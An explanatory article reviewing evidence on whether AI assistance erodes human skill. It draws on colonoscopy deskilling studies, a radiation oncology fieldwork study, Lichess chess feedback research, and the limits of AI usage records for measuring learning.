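People who use AI at work are rarely tested without it, so we seldom find out what they could do alone. Colonoscopy is a partial exception. As part of a trial, four centres in Poland used AI software on some days and not on others, which left a record of how doctors performed without it.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The AI software marks suspected growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them.

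*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from about three months before the centres introduced the software with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
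|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent interval, 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused this drop, it reduced the skill of even very experienced doctors within months.

The last column shows how a hospital could miss such a loss. If it compared only the days with and without AI after the software arrived, AI would seem to add about 3 points, even though the doctors' detection rate with AI was no higher than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way, because the doctors who do the unaided examinations in those trials also use AI on other patients.

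### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so the analysis could not fully adjust for it.

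The centres also became busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection times, so they couldn't check whether doctors hurried. Either explanation would also account for the fairly low detection rate with AI on.

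Some of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Rates at the two centres that started highest, at 29.4 and 39.7 percent, fell by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points, while rates at the other two fell less. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but also suggest that centres with lower rates had less room to fall.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, collect the published criticisms, including the small number of doctors and the lack of a significant fall in other measures. They find the second hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, but that criticism is weaker than it looks. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but these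 are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

Even if AI did cause the lower detection rate, the doctors may not have become worse overall. In a letter to the journal that published the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who use a reliable tool practise part of their job less and focus more on other parts. Doctors might spend less effort spotting growths and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. The Polish data don't show whether the doctors improved at anything else, so this is also a conjecture.

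In their reply to the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials with proper control conditions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) similarly concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### Taking the software away again

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later study in Norway, analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to identify the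 growth.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but not the experienced ones. Pedersen and colleagues had expected any improvement to last after the doctors stopped using the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors kept almost none of their gain. The unadjusted results suggest they kept more than half, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, so there were more polyps to find. Neither group's performance after AI differed significantly from its performance before.

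This result could still be consistent with the Polish one. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. A fall of 3 or 4 points would fit both studies.

The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. Doctors who are used to waiting for a mark on the screen might look less carefully on a day without AI, but recover the habit of searching after it is gone for good. That would be a lapse in attention more than a lost skill, though it would be just as bad for a patient examined during the lapse.

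For the less experienced doctors, an unchanged detection rate isn't entirely reassuring. On average, 17 months passed between their examinations in the first and last phases, and they might have improved over that time without AI. If so, the software could have held them back without causing a decline. The study can't rule this out because every doctor used AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

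A doctor's detection rate may also stay the same while their ability to find dangerous growths declines. In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and others, doctors' detection rates without AI held up well. But a critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that examinations without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, however, so the patients examined without AI may simply have had more cancer.

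Comparing hospitals with and without AI would provide better evidence. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the hospital system for US veterans. AI devices went to 42 randomly selected facilities, and 97 others served as controls. The devices increased adenoma detection among doctors of all skill levels. To measure how using AI affects doctors' own skills, researchers could switch the devices off for some examinations at the 42 facilities and compare detection rates in those examinations with rates at the 97 controls.

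### A year with cancer specialists

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) examines how doctors' habits change, which detection rates don't measure. The year-long study took place in the radiation oncology departments of a North American hospital system. Its 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design plans for delivering radiation to a tumour. A commercial AI system drafted these plans, and the staff reviewed and adjusted them. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched people work and explain their thinking aloud in 52 sessions.

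Planning became 15 percent faster and the plans improved slightly. But one dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand drafted only one or two after seeing the AI's. Senior doctors seemed to know when to distrust the system, and one ignored its plans in unusual cases. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even when a case was complex.

Some participants noticed their own skills declining, although Macnamara and colleagues feared that people wouldn't. One senior doctor said "My intuition is rusting", and explained that he used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. Their managers had little reason to worry, and one administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?"

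Almost all the evidence for lost skill is self-reported, and someone who now finds manual planning tedious might feel slower at it than they are. The researchers did ask a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, which took them longer than it used to, but this was an informal workshop exercise. The study had no comparison group, and partway through, the researchers added a feature that showed who had made earlier decisions and why, to discourage overreliance. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how much skill people lose or to show that AI caused the loss.

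The study is more useful for showing how a loss of skill might happen. The dosimetrist who drafted fewer plans was getting less practice, as in the models of delegation, and the department's results would not have shown it. To stay in practice, one staff member made at least one plan a week without AI. Another started a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan before running it, with a coffee for whoever came closest. The bet made people think first without giving up the AI's help, but the researchers didn't test whether it preserved anyone's skill.

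### Chess players who choose their own feedback

Online chess provides much more data, and every game has a result. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, used more than five years of records from 52,000 players on the website Lichess. After a game, players can ask an AI to rate each of their moves and show what the best one would have been. Unlike the students in the chess-training experiment who could reveal the best move during a game, these players get help only after making all their own decisions.

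Players used this feature unevenly. Of their first 50 games, they analysed 1.2 on average. Most analysed none, and one analysed 49.

Riedl and Bogert have revised the paper since 2024, and their main conclusion about learning has changed. In an earlier version, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, they reported that people were far more likely to seek feedback after a success than after a failure, even though feedback on failures improved their later play and feedback on successes made it worse. In the revised version, they conclude that AI feedback has no effect on learning on average, and that the players who used it improved because they were more motivated.

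Suppose keen players analyse ten games each and gain 50 rating points, while the rest analyse none and gain 20. The feedback could explain the 30-point difference, but if the keen players also study openings and practise more, they might have gained 50 points without it.

To separate feedback from motivation, Riedl and Bogert use what economists call a control function. In its simplest form, this consists of two equations:

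feedback use = a + bz + v

improvement = c + β × (feedback use) + γv + random variation

Here z affects how much feedback people seek but has no other effect on their improvement. The term v is the part of their feedback use that z doesn't explain, including the influence of motivation. Adding v to the second equation accounts for motivated players improving more anyway, so β measures the effect of the feedback itself.

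Suppose some players happen to have a more visible analysis button, and they analyse four more games than other players on average but improve no more. Then β is zero, and the 30-point difference in the example comes from how keen the players are. The method works only if z has no effect on improvement except through the number of games analysed. If the more visible button also led people to play more games, the estimate would be wrong.

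We should therefore be cautious about the earlier finding on successes and failures, because people who are willing to study their defeats may be the kind who improve anyway. Even if the average effect is zero, studying defeats could help while studying victories does harm. To find out, we would need to vary which games people analyse, which a website could do by offering a free analysis after randomly chosen games.

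### A wider skill gap and fewer strategies

In both versions, Riedl and Bogert find that access to AI feedback widens the gap between strong and weak players. Strong players ask for feedback more often and make better use of it. According to the earlier version, they are also far more likely to ask after a failure. The gap can widen even if the average effect is zero. If feedback raised strong players' ratings by 10 points and lowered weak players' by 10, the average wouldn't change but the gap would grow by 20.

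This differs from studies in which AI helps less skilled workers most. Many of those studies measured how well people did while using the AI, and a weak player who copied its moves would play much better. Learning from its analysis takes more effort and some existing understanding of chess. The results may also differ because experiments often give everyone the AI and a good reason to use it, while players on Lichess decide for themselves whether to use it and how much effort to put in.

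Feedback also made players more alike, as they narrowed their range of strategies and specialised in the same areas. To argue that AI caused this, Riedl and Bogert use 42 major updates to the website as natural experiments, since individual players don't choose when an update happens. If strategies become less varied when an update changes access to AI feedback, keen players choosing to use it is an unlikely explanation. However, this argument assumes that the updates affect strategies only through AI feedback, and a major update might change other things too.

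The evidence on diversity is therefore stronger than the evidence on what individuals learn. It also reveals a harm that testing people one at a time would miss. Players as a group might explore fewer ideas even if none of them became worse at chess.

### What usage records leave out

Researchers can study learning on Lichess because it records how well people play. The companies that run general AI assistants have far more data, but it mostly shows what people asked for and what the AI produced. These records therefore show people using skill they already have (the stock) much more readily than they show people acquiring new skill (formation). Fan calls this the "stock–formation gap".

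Suppose an experienced doctor and a trainee each ask an assistant to list the possible causes of a fever. The two conversations might be identical, but the doctor is saving time on something they can already do, while the trainee may be missing practice or learning from a good example. We can't tell from the records which user is the trainee, or what either could do the next day without the assistant.

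The people in the records also tend to be skilled already. Fan compared AI use across 670 US occupations and found average exposure of 12 to 13 percent in occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree, and below 1 percent in those that require little preparation. These are averages for occupations, so a particular user could be an expert or a beginner. Some users are certainly learners, since about one in eight conversations on a major assistant concerns coursework.

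Comparing results with and without AI doesn't solve the problem if the tasks differ. The 181 university students in Fan's data did much better on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they couldn't. The exams also had higher stakes and a different format and timing, so the difference can't be attributed to AI.

A learning platform with built-in tests offers a better comparison, and Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on one. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve. They later did worse on supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones. The unsupervised results alone would have suggested that students were learning more.

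To close the gap for general assistants, researchers would need to link several records for the same person, with that person's consent:

- what they could do alone before using the AI
- which parts of each task they did themselves
- how well they did alone afterwards, both immediately and after a delay, including on new problems about the same topic

Fan expects that such a study would need thousands of people, because the effects of everyday use are probably smaller than those in experiments. Even in a study that large, people would choose how to use the AI, so Fan also proposes randomly assigning them to different kinds of help. Major assistants already offer learning modes, but Fan found no evaluation published by mid-2026 of whether any of them improves learning.

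Linked records could also harm the people they describe. A teacher who saw that a student often asked for answers might mark the student down, and software that classifies conversations could misread students writing in a second language. Fan recommends keeping the records away from anyone who grades or disciplines students and never using them for important decisions about an individual.

Hospitals are in a better position to collect such records because they already know who did each examination and often what the laboratory found. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular periods with the AI off. To learn whether AI causes any change, hospitals would also need to start measuring well before they introduce it and stagger its introduction, much as Wang and Baiocchi propose.
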